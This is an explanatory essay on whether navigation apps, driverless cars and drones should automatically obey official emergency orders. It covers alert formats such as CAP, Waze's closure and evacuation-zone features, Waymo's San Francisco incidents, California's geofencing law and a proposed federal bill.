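# Should AI systems automatically obey official emergency orders?

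## Official emergency signals and how machines receive them

When a wildfire, flood or chemical leak threatens a place, a governor may declare an emergency, a sheriff may order a neighbourhood to leave, a weather office may warn of high wind, and a highway department may close a road. Each of these is an official emergency signal, meaning any message from a public authority about an emergency that a machine could receive. Navigation apps, driverless cars and other AI systems can now receive many of these signals, and some can act on one before a person has read it. Whether they should obey automatically depends partly on the machines and partly on how good the signals are.

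The Hawk Fire near Reno, Nevada, is a fair example. Officials received the first reports just after 11 a.m. on Saturday, 22 August 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Thousands forced to evacuate parts of Reno, Nevada, as new wildfire rages* (2026). Authorities ordered people to leave areas west and northwest of the city. The fire then jumped US 395, a main highway, and closed part of it, according to the satellite institute CIMSS's *Hawk Fire forces evacuation orders for parts of the Reno, Nevada area* (2026). The sheriff's instructions, reported in 2 News Nevada's *Hawk Fire prompts numerous area road closures* (2026), closed ramps and the northbound highway from Parr Boulevard but left the southbound side open.

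Suppose a driver on an evacuated street had asked a navigation app for the quickest way to the Reno-Sparks Convention Center, which was taking in evacuees. The app has a map and the recent speeds of other cars, but it receives the sheriff's statement about Parr Boulevard only if somebody has turned it into data. Otherwise, the app may choose a closed ramp. Even with that data, the designers still had to decide beforehand whether the app would mention the closure, steer drivers around it, or block all routes through it.

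There are three main views on how an AI system should respond to an official emergency signal. Under binding obedience, the system follows the signal, and neither its user nor its operator may decline. Under a default with override, the system follows the signal unless the user deliberately overrides it. Under independent judgement, the system weighs the signal alongside other evidence, such as sensor and traffic data. How sensible each view seems depends a good deal on the signal.

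### Four kinds of signal

An emergency declaration is a legal act that opens special powers, funds or rules. Nevada's governor, Joe Lombardo, declared a state of emergency in Washoe County, which includes Reno, as FOX Weather's *Human-caused Hawk Fire destroys dozens of homes in Nevada* (2026) reported. The state was still seeking a presidential declaration, for federal help, when crews had the fire 95% contained, according to 2 News Nevada's *Hawk Fire reaches 95% containment as Nevada seeks presidential emergency declaration*. Neither declaration could have given drivers directions, so requiring AI systems to obey emergency declarations, taken literally, would change almost nothing for a navigation app. A declaration can matter to other machines, since it may trigger legal limits on prices, for instance, but someone has to look up those limits elsewhere.

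A protective order is an official instruction to the public, usually from local authorities, to evacuate, stay indoors or keep out of an area. *Thousands of people under evacuation order from wildfires in Spokane, Wash* (Griffiths, 2026) quotes the order that covered large parts of the city in August 2026: "Leave NOW! This may be your only notice." A machine could carry out part of this order by keeping people outside the area from driving in and offering those inside a way out. But the wording doesn't specify a road or destination, so the machine would have to work out the route itself.

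Warnings describe a danger and sometimes ask people to prepare, but they don't order anyone to move. The National Weather Service issues them for severe weather, and local officials issue them too. During the Hawk Fire, tens of thousands of people lived in areas with "be ready to evacuate" status, which meant packing a bag and staying alert. A warning gives a routing system no order to obey, but the system can display it or count it against a route.

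A road closure officially bars traffic from a stretch of road, and of the emergency signals it comes closest to something a computer can simply execute. Closures also tend to come from a different office than evacuation information. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management, for example, sends the public to a county page for evacuation information and to a separate service, Nevada 511, for highway closures. An app that subscribed to only one of them would miss either the evacuation information or the closures.

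Announcements don't always fit these categories. Washoe County Sheriff Darin Balaam said of leaving early, "I would ask you please to do that", which is stronger than a warning but weaker than an order. *Human-caused wildfire approaches Reno, Nevada, forcing thousands of evacuations* (Raby, Brook and Seewer, 2026) reported that authorities "encouraged" some 90,000 people to evacuate. People can respond to the tone of such a request, but a program needs someone to assign it a category.

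### What a CAP message contains

Many authorities issue their orders and warnings in one standard data format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). OASIS, a nonprofit standards body, publishes it, and OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) defines each field. Two codes come before the substance. One marks the message as actual, an exercise, a test or a draft, and a program that skipped it would evacuate people for a drill. The other marks it as a new alert, an update or a cancellation, so that officials can withdraw a mistake by pointing to the earlier message. The fields that matter most to a machine deciding what to do are these:

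| Field | Must the sender fill it in? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Yes | A globally unique identifier for the originator |
| Area | A description in words, yes; a shape, no | Place names, plus an optional polygon, circle or geographic code |
| Urgency | Yes | Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future, Past or Unknown |
| Severity | Yes | Extreme, Severe, Moderate, Minor or Unknown |
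| Certainty | Yes | Observed, Likely (above about 50%), Possible (about 50% or less), Unlikely or Unknown |
| Response type | No | A code such as Evacuate, Shelter, Avoid, Prepare or AllClear |
| Instruction | No | Free text telling recipients what to do |
| Expiry | No | A date and time |

As the middle column shows, senders must grade urgency, severity and certainty, which a system needs in order to weigh a signal against other evidence. They may leave out the map outline of the affected area, the code for the recommended action and the expiry time, which an obedient system can hardly do without. If a message has no expiry time, OASIS lets each recipient decide when it lapses, so two equally obedient apps could stop obeying at different times. An alerting system that adopts CAP can require more than the standard does, but a developer can't assume that every system does.

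The response codes also depend on the free text. "Evacuate" means relocating as the instruction describes, and "Avoid" works the same way. A language model can read such an instruction where older software could not, but doing so means interpreting the order, which requires some judgement even when the system obeys.

OASIS designed the format with several situations in mind, including a fire at an industrial site that might explode. The commander on the scene orders everyone within half a mile to evacuate, but tells people several miles downwind, under the drifting plume, to stay indoors. An app that treated the alert as a general evacuation order would send the downwind households onto the road under the plume.

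CAP has no dedicated field for a road or a direction of travel. The Parr Boulevard closure applied to only one direction of US 395, but a polygon drawn over the highway would wrongly suggest that both were closed. Officials could specify the direction in the free text, or in an extra parameter that a particular system is built to read.

### From the alert desk to the phone

In the United States, most official emergency alerts can pass through one gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2006 after the poor warnings about Hurricane Katrina, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes how an alert is sent. A county, state or tribal authority first applies to FEMA for permission and obtains FEMA-approved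 software. In an emergency, its staff write the alert and submit it. IPAWS authenticates the sender, checks that the message is valid under the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), and passes it on to broadcasters, mobile carriers, weather radio and internet services. It doesn't check whether the information in the alert, such as the location of a fire, is correct.

Cell towers send Wireless Emergency Alerts, the messages that make phones sound an alarm, to every compatible phone in the target area, including visitors' phones, with no sign-up required. Owners can turn local alerts off. These alerts depend on a person reading the screen, so they are a poor input for a routing system. FEMA's *All-Hazards Information Feed* is a better source for software. It carries every public IPAWS alert, digitally signed by the issuing authority, to companies that have signed an agreement with FEMA.

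An alert stays on that feed for 30 minutes or until it expires, whichever comes first, but an evacuation can last for days. An app that treated the feed as a list of every alert in force would drop an evacuation order half an hour after picking it up, so the developer has to store each alert and track updates and cancellations. An empty feed also doesn't prove there is no emergency, because state and local use of the system is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that before Katrina made landfall, officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts through the broadcast system that IPAWS later absorbed. Some official information still goes out through other channels. In Reno, the sheriff urged residents to follow Watch Duty, an app that maps fires in real time.

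### How a closure gets onto the map

Road closures mostly reach navigation apps through separate feeds. Waze, which Google owns, runs Waze for Cities, a free programme for transport departments, emergency services and other public agencies. According to *Feed Setup*, Waze's guide for agencies, an agency posts a file of its closures at a web address, Waze's staff review it, and Waze's system then collects new data every few minutes. Agencies without a feed can draw closures by hand in Waze's map editor. Closures sent to Waze also appear on Google Maps.

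Waze's *CIFS specification* defines a format that is much closer to an instruction than CAP is. An entry gives the street, a start time, and a line of coordinates whose order shows which direction of traffic is affected, so an agency can close a road to northbound traffic only. If the type is "ROAD_CLOSED", Waze closes the road. Any other type, such as an accident or a flood hazard, produces a pop-up and has no direct effect on routing. An agency that files a flooded road as a weather hazard therefore warns drivers but doesn't close the road in Waze, even if it meant to. If a closure entry has no end time, the closure lasts 14 days.

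Many local governments keep their maps in ArcGIS, software made by Esri. In 2025 Esri introduced a tool that let them share road closures with Apple Maps and TomTom. It extended the tool to Google Maps and Waze in July 2026, according to Esri's *ArcGIS Users Can Provide Road Closure Data to Additional Consumer Apps* (2026). A local official draws the closed stretch once, marks it as a hazard and estimates when the closure will end. To reach Google Maps and Waze, the agency also has to join Waze for Cities and register the same map layer there. Esri counted more than 100 communities worldwide sharing closures this way, a small number compared with the roughly 3,000 counties in the United States alone. However, many other agencies send their data to Waze directly.

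An official using a drawing tool to mark a road closure still has to decide exactly which stretch and which directions are closed. News reports can leave this unclear. 2 News Nevada reported that US 395 was closed in one direction from Parr Boulevard, while FOX Weather reported that it was closed in both directions through parts of the area. The closure may have grown, or the two outlets may have meant different stretches.

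Navigation apps don't have to follow an agency's road closure, even if it is drawn correctly. According to Esri's *Road Closures FAQ*, mapping companies compare closures with other data and may not show every one, and their apps will not use an official detour to route traffic. Waze automatically suspends a closure when a significant number of vehicles enter the closed stretch in a short time, then restores it when the traffic stops. It also creates its own closures where cars stop appearing. If an agency's closure overlaps with one from a volunteer Waze map editor, the one that starts later takes over, even if it is the volunteer's.

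This is already independent judgement, applied to the easiest of the four signals to obey. It is useful because agencies forget to reopen roads. It is harder to assess in a fire, when many cars on a closed road may mean that police have reopened it or that people are fleeing along it.

### What a routing system does with a signal

A routing system stores the road network as a graph, a set of junctions joined by links. Each link has a travel time, which the system adjusts as traffic changes, and the system looks for the route with the lowest total time. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outward from the starting point. It repeatedly takes the nearest junction whose shortest time it has not yet fixed, fixes that time, and checks whether going through the junction is a quicker way to reach its neighbours. Commercial systems add shortcuts for speed but use the same principle.

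A closure removes a link. Nothing else about the calculation changes, and no amount of congestion elsewhere will bring the road back. To discourage travel through an area, the designer can leave the links in place and add a charge of *p* minutes each time a route enters:

route cost = sum of link times + *p* × number of entries into the area

Suppose the highway through a threatened area takes 12 minutes and the road around it takes 20. If *p* is 5, the app counts the highway as 17 minutes and still chooses it. If *p* is 10, the app counts it as 22 minutes and sends the driver around. If the road around then jams and takes 30 minutes, the app sends people back through the area, whereas an app that had removed the link would have kept them in the jam. Either result could be wrong, depending on how dangerous the area is, which *p* expresses as a guess in minutes.

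When a navigation system receives an evacuation order, it has to block roads leading into the zone while keeping roads leading out. If the programmer deletes every road inside the zone, the system can't give a route to the drivers who need to leave. It also needs separate closure data to know which ways out are open.

### The ladder of responses

A machine can respond to an emergency signal in five ways, from weakest to strongest. It can display the signal, as Google Maps does when someone views an area with a wildfire. It can warn people whose plans the signal affects, as Maps does when a driver selects a route into a crisis area. It can change the default. Engadget's *Google Maps will navigate you away from crises* (2019) reported that Maps would alter routes to avoid a crisis where possible, and Waze defaults to the way around some evacuation zones but still lists the faster route. It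 can block an option, as Waze does when it removes an actively closed road from every route it offers, though a driver can ignore the app. Finally, the machine can act on the signal itself. California law now envisages a driverless car leaving an area when it receives an official's message, with no driver to consult.

Binding obedience belongs on the top two rungs, and a default with override belongs on the middle one. Independent judgement has no fixed rung, because the machine chooses one and can change it later, as Waze does when it lifts a closure. The views therefore differ on who chooses the rung as well as how high it should be. The kind of signal also limits the choice. A declaration doesn't identify any roads for a router to block, and a closure that the app only displays will do little for a driver who is watching the road.

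Displaying an emergency alert or warning in a vehicle helps only if someone inside can respond, and a driverless taxi on its way to pick up a passenger is empty. So its operator must decide in advance whether the car will change its route, and whether anyone may overrule it.

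## The case for binding orders: driverless cars in California

Since 1 July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers in California have been able to send a driverless-car company an emergency geofencing message, which directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. The company has two minutes to pass the direction on to its fleet, and the law gives neither the company nor its passengers a right to refuse. This is close to binding obedience, and its supporters include firefighters who have encountered the cars in the road.

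State lawmakers passed the rule in a 2024 bill, AB 1777. The two incidents that now dominate the debate happened later, so they didn't prompt the law, but they have led officials to ask for stricter rules.

### What went wrong in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and in at least two of those cases emergency crews did it. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

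Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. With so many lights out, a great many cars asked at once. This created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. By Waymo's count, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure can't be combined with SFCTA's to give a failure rate, because Waymo counted crossings and SFCTA counted cars. Still, the cars could evidently handle many dark junctions, and the backlog of requests seems to have caused much of the disruption.

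Waymo representatives told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that the surge had also slowed answers on the company's hotline for emergency services. City officials complained of slow and unreliable responses, including one that took almost an hour. Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over, after officials had urged residents to stay off the streets. The geofencing rule was still six months from taking effect, and Waymo itself decided when to pause.

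On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for fireworks, and some then spent over three hours stuck behind Waymo cars, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. The mayor, quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), said the cars were already struggling before the show began. By the end, they had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and trapped the city's shuttle buses. More than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for the show.

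Firefighters also describe smaller incidents on ordinary days. Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that officers had written 31 internal reports about driverless cars. In some cases, a Waymo facing a fire engine detected its siren and stopped. Stopping for a siren is sensible in most places, but in these cases it left the car in the engine's path. Crews can scan a code on the vehicle to report the problem, though Elias said this works only some of the time. Thirty-one reports over several years is a small number for a fleet that drives all day, but it includes only the incidents that officers wrote up.

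### Why officials want orders that bind

A police officer at a cordon can wave a human driver away, and the driver will usually understand. To move an empty car, the officer has to reach somebody at the company. In his office's statement *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, state senator Dave Cortese said crews need "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail." But if the company may weigh the officer's request against its own view of the traffic, the car may still be in the way after the officer gets through.

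Driverless cars running the same software may also all make the same mistake at a dark junction, where human drivers would make a variety of mistakes. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told supervisors that the cars sometimes travel in a long line and that when the first is confused, "the rest turn into paperweights", KQED reported. On this view, correcting a fleet-wide mistake requires an instruction that reaches every car at once.

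The crew at a fire also knows things about the emergency that the company may not, such as where the hoses will run, which street the ambulances need and whether the building might come down. The company knows where its cars are, but hasn't always been willing to share what it knows about them. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet. It's hard for a city to trust a company's judgement in an emergency if it can't find out how well the company handled the last one.

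Lurie, who wants driverless cars in San Francisco, wrote to the state, "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." A good record over millions of ordinary miles may show little about how a driving system will handle a blackout. Emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so they are the situations in which a developer has the least evidence that the system's own judgement is sound.

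Officials can also argue that wrongly ignoring an order does more harm than wrongly obeying one. If a car obeys a needless order, someone takes a longer ride and the company loses some fares. If it ignores a sound order, an ambulance may arrive late. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a sound order does 20 times as much harm as obeying a needless one. Obeying is then the better policy even if most orders are needless, as long as more than one in 21 is sound. The calculation changes if obeying can itself injure people, as when a car ordered to avoid a wildfire zone can't pick up someone there who has asked for a ride out.

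I find no answer to that problem in the officials' statements, which are almost entirely about cars that get in the way.

### Section 38751, step by step

The rule is section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. It applies to companies whose cars run with no human operator inside. For example, a fire captain might find gas leaking at a junction and want the cars kept out.

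In practice, the captain's department needs to prepare in advance. An official who wants to start sending emergency geofencing messages notifies the company, which then has up to 30 business days to provide the necessary information, such as where to send them.

The captain doesn't need an emergency declaration or permission from a court or a governor. An emergency here is any sudden and unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The power belongs to "emergency response officials", an open-ended category that includes dispatchers, police and other first responders.

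A fire captain can send the message by any commonly available means of communication and identify the place by a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary method. A captain standing in the street therefore doesn't need to issue a CAP alert or draw a shape on a map. But the cars have to stay out of an area, so if the captain names only an intersection, somebody at the company, or its software, must decide how many blocks to clear. The section has no procedure for checking that the sender is a fire captain.

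The captain must also set an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and may extend it later. Once the message arrives, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the section sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

If the problem is one particular car, the captain can phone the company. The company must keep a free emergency line open whenever its cars are on public roads, and a person who can see the status of the whole fleet must pick up within 30 seconds. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let the captain move it, or make it move as the captain directs. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device that reaches a remote operator within 30 seconds. During the blackout, the response took almost an hour. It is harder to tell whether companies meet the new standards. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency,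 complained in a letter to the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the DMV's draft rules didn't require companies to submit data on the 30-second standard.

### What a company risks by ignoring a message

Section 38751 sets no fine for ignoring a geofencing message. It bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or expanding a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the duties on the telephone line, the voice device and the manual override. That condition doesn't cover the geofencing duty, which is in a different subdivision.

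The California DMV partly closed this gap in its own regulations. Its *Order to Adopt* requires companies whose vehicles weigh less than 10,001 pounds to include geofencing in their certifications when they apply for a driverless testing permit, renew one or change its terms. The department can also restrict or suspend a permit, which is a much larger threat to a robotaxi company than a fine.

The DMV has used powers of this kind. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 the department ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The DMV's regulations define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep operating while the department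 investigates. The order shows that the department will restrict a large operator, though it did not involve a geofencing message. A company that occasionally ignored a fire captain might be a harder case, since the DMV would have to decide that the lapses justified penalizing the whole business.

Cities wanted a penalty they could pursue themselves. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), Damon Conklin, who lobbies for California's cities, argued that existing law didn't require companies to send anyone to a car blocking the road, which could leave local crews to deal with it. The legislature responded with SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2028. City attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue over specified violations, according to the official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Companies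 will face fines of up to $10,000 if their cars block emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

The fine is for the obstruction itself, so it would apply even if the city had sent no message. In some ways that is a better incentive than the two-minute rule, because it gives a company a reason to clear the road by whatever method works. However, a car could hold up an ambulance for 29 minutes without reaching the threshold for a fine.

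In July 2026 Supervisor Connie Chan's office said San Francisco's city attorney was drafting a city fee to recover costs when a driverless car impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report.

### How a ban became a duty to give directions

The California DMV first proposed a stricter rule than section 38751. Its 2025 draft defined an avoidance area, the place named in a geofencing message, as one where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that sent the message allowed them back in. The department later removed that prohibition. Its *Express Terms* shows both the original wording and the replacement. The department then described the final rule to the public in language similar to what it had removed.

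| Text | What it requires | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Section 38751, as FindLaw gives it | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | When the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it |
| First draft, in the California DMV text | The company directs its fleet, and no driverless car may operate in the area | When the agency that sent the message clears it |
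| Final rule, in the California DMV order | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | When the stated time runs out, unless an official extends it |
| Press release, April 2026 | Cars inside must exit and no others may enter | When the incident ends |

San Francisco, the city that had suffered most from the cars, objected to the draft. In a letter prepared with the police and fire departments, SFMTA asked the DMV to restore the stated duration so that orders would lapse by themselves. Under the draft, somebody would have had to remember to cancel every message, which SFMTA warned would take up the time of dispatchers and first responders. The drawback of a stated duration is that a two-hour order would expire during a six-hour fire if a busy captain forgot to extend it.

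The California DMV also removed the ban on operating in the area, which San Francisco's letter hadn't asked it to do. Commenters had argued that the draft imposed requirements beyond those of section 38751, and the department agreed with them in its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The change matters if a company issues its direction after 90 seconds but one of its cars is still in the avoidance area an hour later. Under the draft, that car would have been operating where the rules prohibited it. Under the final rule, the company has probably complied with the message, since it only had to issue a direction. The DMV could still act against the company's permit, but it would have to argue that the fleet was unsafe.

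Dispatchers who learned about the rule from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) could easily expect more than the rule requires. In that press release, the DMV announced that driverless cars are "not permitted to enter" the area for the duration of the incident, that any car already inside must exit, and that cars violating the restriction may face permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. Further down, the release correctly describes the duty as directing the fleet within two minutes. Only the regulation binds the companies. A captain who has read only the top of the release may send a crew into a street assuming it will be empty, or assume that the order will last as long as the fire.

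### When a car has no way out

On 4 July 2026, many of the driverless cars were stuck in the same traffic jam as everyone else, and some sat there until their batteries died, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). A direction to leave would have reached them within two minutes, but they could not have obeyed it. A strict ban would not have moved them either, and it would have put the company in breach.

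The other powers in section 38751 help a little. A remote operator can move a car as an official directs, which is useful if the car has stopped because its software can't determine how to proceed and there is space in front of it. The DMV's regulations also allow a car to break traffic law when the safety of its occupants or others requires it, so a company could presumably let a car cross a solid line to get away from a fire. If the car has a manual override, a firefighter can get in and drive. A car that is boxed in by other vehicles or has a flat battery has to be towed.

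SB 1246 deals with this more directly. From July 2028, companies will have to dispatch local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from an emergency official. When a whole fleet fails in a way that may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, companies must tell the affected cities where their cars are and, where appropriate, send technicians to any cars they can't recover remotely. They must also maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect to need at once. This last requirement addresses the cause of the December 2025 backlog, which an order to leave would not have fixed. With a third of the city dark, cars trying to leave would have had to cross more dark junctions and might have sent the remote workers more requests.

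A geofencing message is much more useful before the cars arrive. If an official had closed the fireworks parking area to driverless cars early in the evening, the 30 or so that later got stuck there might have caused trouble on another street, but they wouldn't have filled the only car park. The case for binding orders is therefore stronger for orders to avoid an area than for orders to leave it, and strongest when officials can foresee the problem.

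### Whether anyone has sent a message

The website Live in the Future reported that nobody issued a geofencing message on 4 July, three days after the rule took effect. That report is weak evidence by itself, but neither KQED's account of the mayor's letter nor ABC7 San Francisco's interview with the fire department mentions a message. The timetable also makes the report plausible, because if San Francisco had notified Waymo on 1 July that it wanted to start sending messages, the company would have had until about mid-August to explain how. It's also debatable whether traffic after a fireworks show, on a date everyone knows, counts as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence".

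No emergency geofencing message sent since then seems to have been reported publicly, so the two-minute rule has no known results to judge it by. Some officials may have sent messages without the public learning of them, because section 38751 doesn't require them or the companies to publish anything. Better evidence should come after July 2028, when SB 1246 will require companies to report quarterly on their responses to requests from emergency officials and the DMV will publish summary statistics.

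San Francisco restricted driverless cars in October 2026 for the ships and air shows of Fleet Week, but it planned the restrictions days ahead. It barred Waymo from picking up or dropping off passengers in the blocks nearest the water in the Marina and around Fisherman's Wharf, and closed much of the Embarcadero to the company's cars, according to *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026). KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reported that the city also kept Waymo and its rival Zoox out of the entire Presidio. An official there attributed the decision to lessons from 4 July. The city had never geofenced Fleet Week before, though it commonly geofences other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. Because planned restrictions give everyone time to agree on a map, they can't show how well a company would respond to a captain's message during a gas leak, when there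 is no time to plan.

### The federal bill

Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district includes part of San Francisco, has proposed a national version. He announced it on 28 July 2026 with the support of the city's mayor and fire chief, according to The Voice's *San Francisco officials back robotaxi federal bill following Waymo incidents* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, had recently written to the companies about interference with first responders.

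The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would let first responders and government agencies at any level issue a "geofence notice" lasting up to 72 hours and reissue it if the hazard continues. The bill defines the notice as a "request", but a company would have to comply to operate cars without a human driver on public roads. The grounds for a notice are broader than California's because they include any "other safety hazard" as well as emergencies and disasters. A crowd at a fireworks show might well qualify.

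The bill is also closer to the outright ban that California's DMV abandoned. It would require a company to comply within two minutes of a notice being issued, or through a process set by the Secretary of Transportation. California counts the two minutes from when the company receives the message, so if a notice took five minutes to arrive, the company could already be in breach of the federal standard but still have two minutes to comply under the state one. The bill does exempt a car that is operating only to leave the area. That would protect a car driving out through traffic, but the wording is less clear about a stationary car.

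The bill's broadest clause would require driverless cars to comply with every emergency order that a human driver would have to obey, from any federal, state, tribal or local government where they operate. An official could then bind the cars by closing a road or ordering people to keep out of an area, without sending the company a geofence or any other special message. The company would have to find out about the order, work out whether it applied to drivers and turn it into instructions the cars could follow. The Secretary would decide the method and have 180 days to write the rules.

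Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, said the company supported efforts to standardise how developers work with first responders, which is not an endorsement of the bill. KQED reported that Mullin acknowledged that public safety agencies would need training and that the bill includes no money for it. Mullin planned to introduce the bill formally on 30 July, and it appears to have gone no further. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. If it lapses, a member would have to introduce it again.

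## The case for leaving the last decision to the driver or the system

The main argument for a default with override is that a car guided by a navigation app, unlike an empty robotaxi, has a driver. The driver can look through the windscreen and listen to a police officer, and may have a reason for the trip that the app has no record of. Supporters of independent judgement reject binding obedience for a different reason. They point out that a machine will often meet an emergency before anyone has sent it a message, so it needs to be able to recognise a fire by itself.

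### How Waze's evacuation zones work

Waze stores an evacuation zone, an area that an authority has ordered people to leave, as a shape on its map. How the app uses the shape depends mainly on when Waze received it.

Suppose a coastal county in Florida prepares for hurricanes by sending Waze a file for each evacuation zone months ahead, labeled with the zone's public name. When a storm approaches and the county orders Zone A to leave, its emergency manager emails Waze the zone's name and the order's start and end times. Waze's staff then switch the zone on. For drivers crossing the county, Waze's default route now avoids Zone A, even if the journey is longer. Drivers can still pick the quicker route through the zone from the list of alternatives, unless Waze shows the roads as closed.

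Drivers whose destination is inside Zone A get a pop-up at the start of the journey and must confirm or cancel the destination. The app has no setting that turns the pop-up off.

If the county draws the zone during the event, as it might for a wildfire, drivers heading for an address inside the zone still see the pop-up. But Waze cautions that the app could send other drivers through the zone until it has fully updated the map.

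The pop-up won't help those other drivers, because driving through an active zone doesn't trigger it, according to Waze's *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*. Someone crossing a newly drawn wildfire zone on the way to another town may therefore get neither a detour nor a warning, and is likely to know less about the fire than the people who live there.

Even when Waze has a zone in advance, a driver may not learn why the default route is so long. There is nothing in Waze's instructions about a label on the faster route. A driver who picks that route to save ten minutes, without knowing about the evacuation order, hasn't really overridden the order.

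The two sets of instructions also differ on whether agencies activate a zone by sending an email or by filling in a request form. An emergency manager would benefit from checking before a storm which method is current.

Waze says its routing around zones supplied in advance is a pilot, live in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach. All of these places are threatened by hurricanes, which can usually be forecast days ahead, and a county can map years ahead which land would flood. Reno isn't on the list, so if the list is current, Waze's feature could have offered at most the pop-up during the Hawk Fire.

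Waze also assesses the scale of each crisis that people submit to it, using benchmarks that include the number of Waze users in the area and the amount of global media coverage. A deadly fire near a small town could score low on both.

### Why leave a way through

Some people have to drive into an evacuation zone. Waze doesn't try to distinguish paramedics from sightseers, and it tells first responders to choose the route through the zone from the list of routes. An app that blocked such routes for all but official vehicles would still guide ambulances, but not a volunteer firefighter in a private car, a bus driver collecting care-home residents or a parent whose child is at home alone.

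Waze also warns users that its data is only as good as what the authorities supply, and that there is "no substitute to drivers' judgment". A zone may be hours out of date by the time a driver reaches its edge, where a police officer may be waving cars through. Official orders have also sometimes endangered the people who obeyed them. If an agency sends the wrong boundaries for a zone, an app with an override will give many people a longer journey, but an app that blocks every road inside them could leave someone without a way out.

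Officials can remove the override by also closing the roads in Waze, so the agency chooses how strict the app will be. An evacuation zone should be enough if a sheriff wants to keep through traffic out of a neighbourhood, but if a bridge is down, the sheriff should get the road closed in Waze too. This division seems sensible because a closure applies to a particular stretch of road while an evacuation zone is a judgement about a whole area, though it works only if someone remembers to send both.

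### Overriding under stress

An emergency is a bad time to ask people for a considered decision. A frightened driver may choose the route with the shortest displayed time, or dismiss the pop-up unread because most pop-ups are trivial. The mistake may also endanger others, since a car stuck in the zone can block a fire engine, and a crew may have to go in to rescue the driver.

How much this counts against the override depends on who uses it. Suppose ten drivers reject the default route for a quicker one through an active zone. If eight are just in a hurry and two are paramedics, a block would prevent eight bad decisions and two necessary journeys. If eight are paramedics, the block would do mostly harm. Waze doesn't seem to have published how many drivers take the route through a zone or why, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to reality.

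Instead of blocking drivers, an app could require them to confirm that they want to enter an area under an evacuation order before it shows them the faster route. Confirming would take a paramedic two seconds, and the extra step would probably deter many people who only wanted to save time. Waze already asks for this kind of confirmation when the destination is inside the zone.

### DJI takes down its fences

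The drone maker DJI once blocked flights in restricted areas and now relies on warnings. It introduced geofencing in 2013 as a voluntary feature to stop customers from straying into restricted airspace around places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its American apps would show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who flies near one gets an alert but can bypass it, according to The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025). The FAA's rules haven't changed, so pilots still need the agency's permission to fly there.

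DJI's alert is a weaker response than Waze's rerouting, which keeps drivers out of the zone by default. A DJI pilot has to act on the alert to stay out.

DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight, and that regulators had caught up since 2013, when few formal rules existed. It also pointed to Remote ID, which lets authorities identify drones in the air. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, said this gave authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules", according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI had already adopted the policy in Britain and several European Union countries, including Belgium, France and Germany, starting in January 2024.

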